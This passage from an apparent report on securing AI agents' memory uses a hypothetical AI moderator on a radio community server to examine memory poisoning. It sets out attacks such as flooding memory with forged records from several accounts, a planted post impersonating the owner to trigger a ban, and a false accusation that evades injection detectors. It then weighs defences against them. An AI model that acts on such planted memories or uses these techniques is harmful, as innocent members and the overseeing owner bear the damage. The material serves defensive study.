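The method needs enough honest memories for comparison. *MemForm* (2026) adapted it for a benchmark and had to skip the check when there was only one record, since one record cannot form a consensus. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that add few records but fails when an attacker floods the memory with consistent forgeries. That paper proposes a rival defence, so its result calls for some caution, but the weakness follows from relying on consensus. On a public server, one person with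 several accounts could plant enough forgeries to form the majority.

Torres and colleagues add that the method does not apply to memories that are plain facts, because these have no lines of reasoning to compare. For example, the moderator's only information about an account might be a note that it belongs to a fraudster.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stopped over 95% of attacks while reducing throughput by about 15%. However, it names different inventors than other accounts do and says the system checks that sources agree before saving a memory, whereas the other accounts describe a comparison after retrieval. The figures may be right, but they need confirmation from a test that clearly used the same system.

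### Expiry and rollback

Some false entries will get past every check, so the owner also needs a way to remove them. Expiry removes them even if she never notices them. A rumour about a shop might last 30 days unless she confirms it, while the record of a warning lasts longer. This would remove many dormant notes, but it would not stop an attack that takes effect the next day.

With rollback, the harness saves versions of the memory and restores one from before the attack. Yang and colleagues left tests of defences to future work, but their MemoryDojo traces show that a cleanup has to remove more than the original poisoned entries. With the improved attack wording, only 37% of the poisoned retrievals in the memory system A-MEM, and 63% in Graphiti, contained the original entries alone. The rest included copies that the agent had made later, so an owner who deleted just the originals by then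 would not have cleaned up those retrievals.

Restoring an old version removes the copies too, but it also removes every true thing the agent has learned since. If the radio server's owner discovers a false entry after three weeks, she may not want to lose three weeks of notes. Records of which entries were derived from which allow a more selective cleanup. The survey of memory security describes a version of this for skills in the memory product Zep, where deleting the record of a past task withdraws the skills that relied on it until somebody repairs them. The owner could also keep warnings in a separate database, so that restoring the notes would not affect the warnings.

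### Limits on public actions

A false note does the most damage when it leads to a public action. The harness can cap how many such actions the agent takes:

maximum removals before the owner responds = removals allowed per hour × hours until she responds

If a cap allows two removals an hour and the person overseeing an AI moderator sleeps for eight hours, a hijacked moderator could remove at most 16 people overnight. The cap works however convincing the attack is, but it would also keep the moderator from removing all the accounts in a real wave of 50 spam accounts overnight. The moderator could hide those accounts' posts in the meantime, which the overseer can easily reverse in the morning.

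Limiting the agent's audience works in a similar way. The agent might answer freely in the thread where somebody asked a question, but need permission to publish a notice to everyone. A mistaken reply misleads only a few readers, who may correct it, while a mistaken notice also reaches people who never see the correction.

Human approval makes most sense for bans and announcements because they are few and hard to undo. If the moderator proposes seven of these a day, the owner makes seven decisions instead of reading thousands of posts. A deceived moderator will write a sincere and persuasive summary of its false reasons, so the harness should show her the original posts, the accounts that wrote them and the exact action. A second AI agent that reads only the moderator's summary is a poor replacement for the owner, as Anthropic's experiment with a supervising agent in its shop suggests.

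Requiring approval also has drawbacks. An urgent removal might wait all night, and an owner who has approved 200 sensible requests may stop reading them carefully.

### One planted post, from channel to ban

Suppose a member wants to get rid of a rival who has never had a warning. He posts that the rival has already had two warnings and that the owner wants the moderator to remove the rival the next time he posts. The table shows how a moderator without design controls processes this message.

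| Step | What happens | What could stop it here |
|---|---|---|
| Public channel | The member posts his claim | Nothing, unless strangers may not post |
| Reading | The moderator takes the claim as news of the owner's decision | A separate reader that passes on only an accusation and the account numbers |
| Daily log | Before compressing the conversation, the moderator saves the supposed decision | A rule against saving orders from non-owners; owner confirmation |
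| Overnight | The entry stays in the log | The owner's review of new entries, followed by rollback |
| Retrieval | The rival posts in the morning, and the moderator finds the entry | A screen that drops directions from untrusted sources |
| Ban | The moderator calls the removal tool | A count of warnings that the agent cannot edit; owner approval |
| Afterwards | The moderator logs the ban, which now looks like a precedent | Reinstating the rival and deleting both entries |

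The warning count is more dependable than the log rule and the retrieval screen because it does not rely on a model to recognise an order that the attacker can reword. The database shows no warnings for the rival, so the removal tool blocks the request regardless of what is in the log.

The relevant control in this case is the rule that no permission can come from conversation. Several other useful controls would do nothing. A limit of two removals an hour would still allow one, expiry after 30 days would come too late, and checking the sender's identifier wouldn't help because the member made his claim under his own name.

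A provenance label would help, but it would not stop an attack by itself. If the log entry begins with the member's account number, the moderator may notice that the person who wants the rival removed is not the owner. The harness could also reject any entry with a non-owner's label as grounds for a removal.

### A false fact with no order in it

The member could make a less obvious attempt by writing that the rival, using another name, sold him a broken receiver last year and never refunded him. He doesn't mention the owner or ask for anything, because the owner's instructions already tell the moderator to keep known scammers out of the sales channel.

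Checks for commands will miss this accusation. Torres and colleagues had a GPT model check their attack emails for prompt injection, and it caught 85% of those that gave orders but only 6% of those that politely stated false information. AM-Sentry's middle policy has the same gap. A fact has a type score of 0, so V is 0 × (1 − o) = 0 however untrustworthy the sender is. If the scoring model rates the accusation as essential but unreliable, U is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and the policy saves it.

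The strictest policy might reject the accusation because it could change the moderator's behaviour. But an honest accusation could do the same, and would get the same scores. If the moderator rejects both, it can no longer learn from victims of fraud.

CaMeL doesn't protect against false accusations either. The reader would correctly report that one account accuses another, and the program would take the plan's branch for accusations, with every step following the owner's wishes.

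The harness can still limit the effect of an unconfirmed accusation. It could save the claim with the accuser's account number, leave the rival's access alone, and ask the owner to look at the evidence. If fraud is common on the server, the harness could hold the rival's new listings until she replies. It could also require a second accuser, but a liar with two accounts could get around that. Human moderators also receive accusations they cannot check, and they usually ask for receipts.

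### Learning from strangers

A community agent must learn from strangers to be useful, because members know which links are scams, which shops have closed and who is harassing whom. An owner might therefore reasonably object that these controls would produce a moderator that is safe but knows nothing. Dash and colleagues see a general tension here, since saving memories freely and recalling them automatically help an agent on long tasks but also make it easier to poison.

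The study tested both harnesses with the same model. Hermes, which saves freely, stored and later used plausible false facts in about 27% of attempts, compared with about 0.5% for OpenClaw. But the study did not measure how many true facts each harness remembered, so OpenClaw may have ignored useful notes as well as harmful ones.

Other studies measured some of the cost:

| Control | Effect on attacks or misuse | Effect on useful work |
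|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo | 77% of tasks solved, against 84% without it |
| AM-Sentry, strictest policy with screen | Under 12% of attacks succeeded on three of four models | Slightly less accurate answers in most set-ups |
| Naming account holders in notes | Misuse fell from 92 of 305 runs to one | Three to five fewer tasks completed per model with clean memory, out of 35 |
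| Keeping only the requester's notes | Misuse fell from 35 of 60 runs to none | No notes left for 44 to 48 of 60 tasks |

The last two rows come from So and colleagues' work on logins, in which nobody attacked the agent. In the last row, a language model guessed whose notes they were. The filter was a perfect safeguard, but it left the agent with almost nothing to remember because most of what the agent retrieved belonged to other people. A moderator that discarded everything strangers told it would similarly have very little to remember.

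AM-Sentry may reduce an agent's usefulness more in a public channel than it did in testing. Torres and colleagues tested it on a simulated office week of 32 emails and calendar events, in which much of the useful information came from coworkers, whom the policy treats as fairly trustworthy. On the radio server, most of what the moderator needs to know comes from people whom the same policy would rate near the bottom for trust.

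Forgetting some things can also improve an agent's performance. *MemGuard* (2026), which describes a different system from A-MemGuard, tested an agent memory that tracks how reliable each entry has proved and retires stale or conflicting ones. It beat the strongest earlier memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on a set of web tasks. The reported tests measured task performance, not resistance to attacks. They suggest that a cautious memory reduces performance less than supposed, because the agent did better without the stale or conflicting entries.

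The objection is strongest against controls that block information, and weaker against those that limit what the agent does with it. When a stranger reports a suspicious link, the radio moderator can hide it within seconds, since that is easy to undo. It can also remember who reported the link and whether earlier reports from that account were right. It doesn't need the power to ban somebody on that stranger's word, and the owner loses little by making that decision herself.
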